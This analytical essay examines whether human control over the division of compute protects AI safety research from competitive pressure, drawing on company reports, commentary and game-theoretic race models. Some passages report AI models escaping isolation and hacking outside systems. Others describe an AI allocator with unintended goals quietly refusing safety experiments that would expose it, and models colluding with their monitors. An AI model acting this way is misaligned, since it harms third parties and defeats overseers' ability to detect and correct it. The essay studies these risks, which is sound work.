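# Does human control of experiment compute protect AI safety research under competitive pressure?

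## How an AI company divides its compute, and who decides

An AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic does nearly all of its work on specialised chips in data centres. It uses them to train new models, run finished models for customers, and carry out many smaller experiments to learn what works. People in the industry call this computing power "compute" and measure it in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the present world as "compute scarce" in taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. As long as compute is scarce, somebody has to divide it among these uses.

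An AI company uses part of its compute for safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm or escape human control. It uses far more for capability research, which makes models more able. People decide the split today, but AI systems do a growing part of the research and could eventually choose which experiments get compute. Some people want humans to keep that choice. Others doubt this would help safety research much, because the humans deciding run companies with rivals, revenue targets and release dates.

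### The uses that compete

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that AI companies should publish how they split their compute, and it sorts every chip-hour by use for that purpose. The shares below come from the paper's example of such a disclosure and are not any company's real figures.

| Use | What runs on the chips | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Models answering requests through apps and programming interfaces | 19%, plus 2% whose output the company then trains on |
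| Safeguard classifiers | Smaller models that check customers' requests for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | Training runs, experiments on algorithms and data, data generation | 64% |
| Other research | Research with minimal effect on capability, including much safety research | 4% |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new racks not yet in use | 7% |

Running an existing model is called inference, and doing so to serve customers is usually called external inference. Companies also run models internally to test them, write code, or generate the practice attempts from which a new model learns. Dean and Larsen divide this internal inference by the work it supports. Experiment compute, the computing power used for research runs, is what remains after subtracting customer use, safeguards and idle chips.

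Monitoring protects people, but it is not research. A company can double its misuse checks without learning anything new about how to make the next model safe, and those checks need chips that a safety experiment could have used. Most idle capacity is not spare, because some of it is held to replace chips that fail in the middle of a run and some has only just arrived.

An AI company's stock of compute is close to fixed in any given week because new capacity takes a long time to arrive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with most of it outside the leading AI companies. But a company has to order new capacity before it knows what demand will be, a problem that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, calls a "cone of uncertainty" in the interview transcribed in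 Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A company that orders too much may go bankrupt, and one that orders too little can neither serve its customers nor keep up with its rivals.

Compute is also flexible. Rao described the same compute as serving model development, internal work and customers in turn, and Anthropic has spent years on software that lets it move jobs between chips of different makes. Because the same compute can serve different uses, those uses compete for it, and a company may be tempted to take it away from safety research.

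OpenAI has published an unusually clear case of chips moving from one use to another. On 7 August 2026 the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, in the part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the company analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held roughly a quarter of the pool and that the pool shrank by only 2 or 3 percent. The company says researchers found other uses for the chips. It broke the figures down by model and not by purpose, so an outsider cannot tell whether safety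 research gained from the move.

Over the long run, serving customers and capability research compete slightly less for compute, because customers' payments buy the next generation of chips and a better model brings in more customers. Safety research does less to bring in revenue for future compute. A company that moves compute to it from customers or capability research, while its rivals do not, may lose some of its lead, revenue or funding. In the rest of this discussion, "competitive pressure" means this potential loss.

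### How people divide it now

The allocator is the person, committee or AI system that decides which work gets compute. Companies publish little about how their allocators work, but the available information suggests a routine process with several layers.

AI companies first divide their compute through periodic budgets. OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024), whose sources said that a safety team publicly promised 20 percent of the company's compute received far less through that process. Needs can also change between budgets. When a training run crashes, an idea turns out better than expected, or a product launch brings a rush of customers, a team may ask for chips budgeted to another team. If the teams can't agree, the request goes to executives. Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has described daily allocation meetings, which he calls collaborative,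 and compute takes up 30 to 40 percent of his time. As his role shows, the people who divide the chips are also responsible for the company's income.

Some claims on compute are exempt from the daily bargaining. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes Rao as saying that Anthropic "will not go below" a certain amount of compute for developing models, even when this means worse service for customers. It matters that a company under commercial strain has adopted such a floor, but it protects model development against customer demand without settling how much of the research concerns safety. A safety floor would set a minimum for the safety share, the fraction of a named pool of compute that goes to safety research. The pool needs naming because the same work is a much larger fraction of research compute than of all compute. Anthropic put its safety share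 for one week in July 2026 at about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development.

Staff below the executive level also allocate compute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists "allocating compute resources for R&D" among a research scientist's ordinary tasks, along with forming hypotheses and designing experiments. For example, a team leader whose quarterly compute budget has room for five runs may have to choose them from twenty candidates.

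Emergencies can override the usual division of compute. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service on which it trained models, then restored it under tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. Most of the chips used for Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Managers can evidently redirect a large block of compute within days when they see a reason to.

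### What automation changes

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and reacting to the result. Automated AI research is AI research and development in which agents do most of the work, from coming up with ideas to writing code and running experiments. No company has reached that point in all areas of its research, but two have published measurements of how close they are.

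Anthropic relies on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction while a human makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs.

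By August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, and more than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, Soni reported for Reuters. Claude had led under 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. These figures come from an index that Anthropic calls a prototype and builds from internal records such as Slack messages, and Epoch AI describes the ratings as quite subjective. The index also exaggerates sudden change because it rates tasks in steps, so a small change that moves a task from level 3 to level 4 counts in full. The 26 percent is therefore rough, but the upward trend is much less doubtful. METR, an independent evaluator, also found evidence of acceleration when it studied Anthropic from August to October 2026.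 It judged that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. METR put wide error bars on this, and according to Globaia's summary, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, not yet from AI working alone.

The number of agents has grown to match, and they are themselves a quickly growing use of compute. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across the company, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. OpenAI, which counts differently, reports a lower ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in its research organisation, but there too agents did less total work than people until June. The median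 OpenAI researcher now uses more than $600 of agent time a day at customer prices, and the top tenth of users each use more than $7,000.

Now that writing code takes so little human time, other parts of research limit its pace. OpenAI argues that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. It names compute as "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks fall away. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company warns that its supply of chips had also grown considerably, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time but still use compute, so the question becomes which experiments are worth running.

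Compute allocation matters more when AI agents can write the code for experiments. When a good idea took three months to code, the number of experiments a team could run depended largely on its programmers, and a safety team with strong engineers could do a lot with a modest compute budget. Agents remove that constraint for every team. Each team then has more experiments ready than it can run, so its compute budget determines more of what it gets done.

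### What "human control" can mean

Somebody who says that humans should stay in control of research compute may have any of three decisions in mind.

The research agenda covers which problems to work on, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. OpenAI states that its people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It adds that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That small fraction is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because plans are short. An agent can write a hundred pages of code to run an experiment and a single sentence recommending that the team drop it.

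A company also divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, which sets the share that safety gets. These decisions are large and fairly few, and a committee can make them in a meeting.

The last is the approval of individual experiments, where the volume of work makes human review difficult. In August 2026, Anthropic's automated monitor screened more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Each experiment involves many agent decisions, so there are far fewer experiments than decisions, but the ratio gives an idea of how little humans can review. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produce. Toner and colleagues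 expected automation to leave less time for human review, and competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can.

A company can have humans make one of these decisions and automate another. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves, without human approval of individual designs. They worked for 800 cumulative hours and spent about $18,000 on compute. Conversely, executives might name safety as a top priority while software assigns the chips, hour by hour, to whatever work seems likely to produce the quickest gain.

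Even when an executive signs off on how compute is divided, an AI system may have largely made the decision. Suppose the system collects the teams' requests, forecasts what each project will yield and drafts next quarter's split, and the executive signs it. Formally, a human allocated the compute, but the arrangement could rate a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, with the AI leading and the human approving its output. How much control the executive really had depends on whether they had the time, information and authority to send the draft back.

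The proposal to reserve allocation to humans mainly concerns how a company divides compute between research fields. AI systems could design, code and run the experiments, but a person or a human committee would decide how much compute safety research gets, and no AI system could change that amount. Supporters of the proposal want to prevent a system that humans do not fully understand from directing resources towards its own further development.

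Critics object that human managers are under competitive pressure too. A manager who fears losing the lead or missing a revenue target can cut safety compute as readily as an AI would, and these critics expect competitive pressure to determine safety's share of compute whether a human or an AI sets the budget.

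## The case for keeping the division of compute in human hands

People who want humans to stay in charge of AI research have written mostly about who may approve a new model or stop a training run, and much less about compute budgets. The case for human control of compute therefore relies on arguments about related decisions, some of which apply to compute better than others.

### What its supporters would reserve

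*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives an unusually detailed list of powers to reserve for humans. In the paper's scenario, a single US government project has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. A civilian-led board with technical expertise would oversee the project. An act of Congress would let the board approve or refuse the training of a large model at a new scale of compute, and the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research. Before a model gained access to more systems, data or computing resources, a supermajority of the board would have to accept a written case that this was safe. The board would also have to approve a plan for automated research that set firm limits on how much authority AI systems may hold.

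A board with these powers could stop an AI system from increasing its own supply of chips, but it would not necessarily protect a safety team's supply. The paper sets no minimum for safety research and limits the board, as far as possible, to judging whether a step is technically safe. It also assumes that much of the competitive pressure is absent. Hastings-Woodhouse expects rivalry to undermine the pause thresholds that companies set for themselves, and sees freedom from that rivalry as a key advantage of a single national project. Even such a project might accept some risk of catastrophe out of fear of foreign adversaries.

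Company leaders have proposed limits too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). On the same day, 30 November, OpenAI said in a statement that it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of both companies, points out that the statement contains no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

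These proposals would give people more say over when AI systems take on more of the research. They leave open who should divide compute between safety and capability research, and what share should go to safety.

### An allocator with unintended goals

Training does not always give an AI system the goals its developers intended. If such a system divided a company's compute, it would decide which safety experiments to run, including some that would detect goals like its own or train them away. A system that acts to preserve its goals would turn down such experiments, though it would not need to turn down all of them. Every team has to drop some experiments for lack of compute, so people could mistake this for the reason the most revealing ones were refused.

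An executive who underfunds safety can do great damage, but the remaining safety researchers may still find the problem and prove the executive wrong. An AI that allocates compute could cut off the research that would show it is unfit for the job. If its decisions also shaped the training of the next model, that model could inherit the fault. Anthropic gave a more general version of this warning in June 2026, writing that recursive self-improvement without adequate safeguards could make it much harder for humans to keep meaningful control over AI development (reported in Fortune, 2026).

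There is good evidence that models inside a company's research systems can pursue goals nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI models compromised the company's research infrastructure during tests of their hacking ability. They got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

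But those models were attempting hacking tasks, not making decisions about budgets. A model that breaks rules during a test may have no lasting tendency to resist correction. How well AI systems judge research proposals is a separate question. The incident makes the danger credible, but it doesn't show how likely it is.

A company might try to avoid the problem by letting an AI system allocate compute under monitoring. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon has listed ways that monitoring fails: the software goes down, people tire of false alarms and stop reading them, and in stranger cases models and their monitors collude. Keeping a human allocator avoids some of these failures, but only if the human can judge independently of the system. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the person who carries out pause orders away from the model while on duty, so that it could not manipulate them. A budget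 committee that relied on AI systems to forecast each project's results would find it hard to take the same precaution.

### Decisions that somebody must answer for

A human who cuts safety compute has a job and a reputation to lose. Colleagues can ask for reasons, a board can dismiss the person, and a court can demand documents. People also have consciences. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that anxiety about AI then grew, and that Amodei and Altman were soon among the leaders urging a slower pace. It is uncertain how much Coxon's resignation influenced them. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* gives Amodei's main reasons as AI's growing ability to improve itself and the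 Hugging Face incident.

A decision at OpenAI later that month is better evidence that staff can change what leaders do. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Liability law can add to this pressure, and Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations.

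People can be held accountable only for what others find out, though. KTVU also reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May 2026 and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. According to Prothom Alo, Reuters found that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about a swarm of the company's agents that took over a German website. A cut to next quarter's safety compute would be harder to detect than a break-in because it has no victim who might notice it, and a court would struggle to connect it to any later injury.

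Executives also answer to investors. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes a warning in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A board can dismiss an executive for neglecting safety or for missing a revenue target, but the missed target is far easier to see. Accountability makes people respond to whoever can punish them, which may not be the people who care most about safety.

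Accountability does not strictly require a human to decide how compute is divided. A company could hold an executive responsible for letting an AI system allocate it, and the system's logs might be more complete than the minutes of a meeting. But the executive could blame the system's recommendation. That is a reason to make a named person answer for the result, whether a person or an AI system divides the compute.

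### Time for others to object

Supporters of human control see the slowness of human decisions as an advantage. An AI allocator that reassigned chips every hour would make more than 2,000 decisions in the time a committee takes to settle one quarterly budget. By the time a safety team noticed that its share was falling, the experiments it had planned might no longer matter. Hastings-Woodhouse makes a similar argument about research as a whole, reasoning that if automation made development 30 times faster, people could need at least 30 times as many hours of review to keep up. The paper therefore recommends a hard limit on how much internally used models may speed up the work.

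People also need some power to act on what they learn. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any staff member who suspected an imminent and extreme risk halt a training run immediately, as workers on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior staff. For less urgent disagreements, the paper recommends a process like that of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. A safety team facing a compute cut could use such a panel if it heard about the cut in time.

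Anthropic is testing a short delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Security and safety researchers may use the model during those days if the company has judged it safe for internal use. This gives them a head start on studying it, but the rule restricts the model and not the chips, so capability researchers can keep using older models. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and that Anthropic's essay does not mention anyone checking whether the company keeps to the 14 days.

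Delay also sets a company back in a race. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reposted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A company under pressure will be tempted to shorten any wait that its rivals do not share. Nor does a delay require humans to divide the compute. A company could hold every allocation proposed by an AI system for two weeks and publish it to staff in the meantime, which would give objectors much of what a slow committee gives them.

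### The race to the top

The arguments so far would hold even if human leaders cared nothing about safety. Amodei's "race to the top" is a reason to expect them to devote resources to it. A company shows by example that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then push its rivals to copy it. Recruitment is the force he describes in most detail. Many people join Anthropic because they admire some practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

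Amodei admits that commercial competition also drives a "very real" race to the bottom. He adds that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, even though being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection, in thezvi, is that a company that leads in order to raise others' standards also draws them into a race to superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach questions the evidence for a race to the top, since rivals may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same regulatory pressure.

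Compute budgets are a difficult case for this theory because recruits can only praise practices they have heard of, such as published research or a delayed release. Few outsiders know how many chips a safety team received last quarter. Team members know, and they can leave if their experiments never run, so they have some influence over budgets that the public lacks.

Amodei supports the theory with a list of commercially costly decisions. Anthropic had an early version of its Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called that choice "very commercially expensive". *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, in which Amodei gave nine more recent examples. Anthropic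 had its Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost it much of a lead of several months. Its protections against biological weapons block enough legitimate work that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. It also refuses to sell to companies controlled from China.

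Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the nine decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Some may also have paid off. Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic* reports that the company's revenue rose from $14 billion to $30 billion by April after it refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, and calls the refusal its best event ever for winning customers. But Amodei says the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future, and its leaders could hardly have counted on such a gain when they refused.

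The larger difficulty is that none of the nine decisions moves compute from capability research to safety research. They concern releases, customers, laws, public reports and a gift of stock. In the exchange, Calvin's complaints do include Anthropic's heavy internal spending on compute to speed up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that this is ordinary business.

### Two pauses in 2026

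OpenAI reallocated compute in response to the July incident. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold until it had better evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems. New monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity being monitored, and Altman said the company had also shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

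*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause as covering only some aspects of training, and Altman still expected to release new models soon. Joshua Saxe, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saw a company "pursuing its self interest" rather than enlightened leadership. Models that break out of their containers do poor work and expose their maker to lawsuits, so fixing them was good business. If Saxe is right, we can expect companies to fund safety work on failures that already hurt them, but we can infer much less from the episode about research into failures that have not yet appeared. Mowshowitz accepts much of this but still gives OpenAI credit, because a company has to be willing to show restraint when it is easy before it will do so when it is hard.

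Anthropic's pause is harder to explain that way. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

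In June, Anthropic supported a pause only if several leading companies in several countries stopped on the same terms. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think this call was genuine. The November delay is some evidence against his view, because Anthropic did not wait for its rivals.

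Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one, and that the company still released its latest products shortly before its shares began trading. The share price rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for other reasons. The essay still concludes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a later start to pretraining does not mean more compute for safety research, since Anthropic's smaller research projects continued and chips not used for pretraining can run other capability experiments.

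Nearly all of these decisions followed a crisis or had a large audience, and ordinary compute budgets are usually set without either. Cutting the safety share by one percentage point gets no press coverage, helps a capability team immediately and may do no visible harm for years. OpenAI's quarterly budgeting, done out of public view, reportedly gave a safety team far less than the fifth of compute it had been promised. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is a partial exception because it drew little public attention, but the company did not yet have much revenue to protect. By February 2026, Amodei was describing the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values as "just incredible", Fortune (2026) reported. Public acts of restraint are therefore weak evidence about private budgets, although critics cannot prove that leaders neglect safety in private, since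 outsiders would not see generous budgets either.

An AI allocator might have unintended goals, which is a good reason to stop AI systems from cutting safety research's compute, and a slow human decision gives people a chance to catch such a cut. Neither point depends on executives wanting to fund safety. Accountable leaders can be punished for neglect that comes to light, but only the race-to-the-top argument gives a reason to expect them to keep spending on safety when it puts them behind, and the best evidence for that argument comes from decisions other than research budgets. For example, a rule that only humans may change the allocation would stop an AI system from cutting safety research from 5 percent of a company's research compute to 2 percent, but executives could still make that cut.

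## The case that competitive pressure decides, whoever allocates

Critics of human control argue that the allocator's goal matters more than whether the allocator is a person or an AI system. If the main goal is to stay ahead of rivals, either one will take chips from safety research whenever an experiment seems to reduce the lead by more than its results would justify.

The argument applies even if managers are careful. A company that moves compute to safety research gives up other uses of that compute alone, but shares the benefit with everyone, including its rivals, because a disaster at one company could harm them all. A company can therefore want the whole industry to devote more compute to safety and still devote too little itself. Game theorists study such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice.

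### A worked illustration

In a simple model, two equal labs, A and B, each put a share s of their research compute into safety research and the rest into capability research. A lab's probability of winning the race is (1 − s)^m divided by the sum of that term for both labs. The exponent m, the intensity of the race, sets how much a small advantage in capability research improves a lab's chance of winning. The winner's system is safe with probability √s, so the first chips used for safety research raise that probability the most. Each lab values only a safe win of its own, so a rival's safe win is worth no more to it than a disaster. These formulas illustrate the argument and do not estimate any real company's chances.

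A lab that slightly raises its safety share, s, makes its own system safer but becomes less likely to win. When the labs start from equal shares, the proportional gain in safety is 1/(2s) per unit of s, and the proportional loss in the chance of winning is m/(2(1 − s)). The lab stops where the two are equal, at s = 1/(1 + m). In a mild race, with m = 1, each lab puts 50 percent of its research compute into safety. As the race intensifies, the share falls to 20 percent at m = 4 and to 5 percent at m = 19. At m = 19, a lab that cut its share to 4 percent would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 percent.

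The table shows what happens at m = 19 when one lab or both try to do better than 5 percent.

| Case | A's safety share | B's safety share | A's chance of winning | A's chance of a safe win | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5% | 5% | 50% | 11% | 22% |
| A moves alone, B stays put | 20% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 23% |
| A moves alone, B makes its best reply | 20% | 13% | 17% | 8% | 38% |
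| Both move | 20% | 20% | 50% | 22% | 45% |

If A moves to 20 percent and B stays put, B nearly always wins, so the outcome is hardly any safer. B's best response is to devote more to safety as well, since A's falling behind leaves it room to do so. The outcome then becomes much safer, but A is still worse off by its own measure. If both labs move to 20 percent, each keeps its chance of winning, and the chance of a safe outcome rises from about 22 to 45 percent. But each lab would gain by returning to 13 percent while the other stayed at 20, so something has to keep them both there.

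A rule requiring both labs to devote at least 20 percent of their compute to safety would keep them at that level. A less intense race or a different goal would also raise the safety share. If each lab counted its rival's safe win as half as good as its own, the equilibrium at m = 19 would rise from 5 to 9.5 percent. If it counted that win as four fifths as good, the equilibrium would be about 21 percent. The formulas are the same whether a person or an AI system allocates the compute, so replacing one with the other changes the result only if the new allocator has a different goal or makes the race more or less intense.

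The illustration is deliberately crude. Its labs have no customers and lose nothing when both slow down, so two labs that cooperated fully would put almost all their compute into safety. Researchers have built more careful models, with conflicting results about what would help.

### What the race models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of rivals cutting corners on safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster. A number e, for enmity, measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is content for a rival to succeed, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

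When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Halving the enmity among the five doubles their safety level to 0.4. If the two teams with full enmity learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. The model's main weakness here is that safety is a setting that subtracts directly from a team's score. No team buys compute, and each chooses its safety level only once.

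*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes compute in its model. Labs buy it at a market price and divide it between safety and performance, and a lab's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. A lab could afford more of both if compute were cheaper, but whether that eases the conflict between them depends on how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

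Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and that doubling performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster to a quarter. A lab that doubles both budgets then lowers those odds by about 29 percent. If doubling performance cut the odds by only 29 percent, doubling both budgets would raise them by about 19 percent. Having more chips therefore doesn't guarantee better odds, even if safety research keeps its share.

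Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one lab makes a safe outcome almost certain, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely. Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they checked each claim by computer at a finite number of parameter settings. The model covers a single period and treats compute as the only input.

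More competitors also make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would also hurt a firm that had left the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can lower the risk when there are few firms, because each then has enough to pursue both safety and speed. These results assume that being first is enormously valuable and that firms divide their resources only once, so they cannot respond later to a rival's choices.

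Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. With this split, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts.

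Gan then calculates how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) before a lab will accept it. Labs acting together would require a reduction of 0.0025, while a racing lab would require 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds. A common rule on capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If one lab slowed down that much alone, its rivals would cut their own capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk would then fall to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

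In this model, a safety floor lowers risk but also leads labs to do more capability research. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of all compute, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, it would be about 4 percent. The two labs in the worked illustration could not increase capability research this way because they had no customers to take compute from.

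The model's most serious weakness on the question of who allocates is that Gan fixes the safety share instead of letting labs choose it. The model can therefore explain why labs race, but it can't show whether they underfund safety. Serving customers earns the labs nothing in the model, so a lab free to choose would move that compute into safety, as Gan acknowledges. Gan also chose the intensity of the contest, rather than measuring it, so that racing labs would spend exactly 50 percent on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, a racing lab requires about 7 times as much as labs acting together, rather than 33 times.

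These four models assume that competitors calculate their best move, which real ones may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a rival's last move strongly predicted a player's next one, while the level of risk had a weaker and statistically uncertain effect. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares leading language models with people in a similar game. A safe move advances a company by 1 step and costs money. An unsafe move advances it by 1.5 steps but raises the chance that it loses everything. The language models followed more extreme policies than the people, who varied more. Who allocates compute may therefore matter somewhat even when the incentives are the same, although a short game with a fixed prize is very different from allocating a compute budget.

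### Pressure inside the company

Executives can observe benchmark scores, revenue and their rivals' releases, but not their company's exact place in a race to build superintelligence. Successful capability research can improve benchmark scores and revenue within a quarter. Safety research is harder to credit because its best result is often that an accident doesn't happen, and executives can't tell whether it would have happened without the research. Safety research may also uncover a problem that delays a product.

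Suppose two teams want the same thousand chips for a month. The capability team forecasts a gain on a coding benchmark, and the sales staff can name customers who would pay for it. The safety team wants to learn whether a model hides its intentions from its monitors. If the team finds nothing, the executive can't tell whether the model is honest or the test was weak. A conscientious executive who compares the two proposals may well choose the coding project. After twenty such choices, safety research has a smaller share of the compute, even though nobody decided to reduce it.

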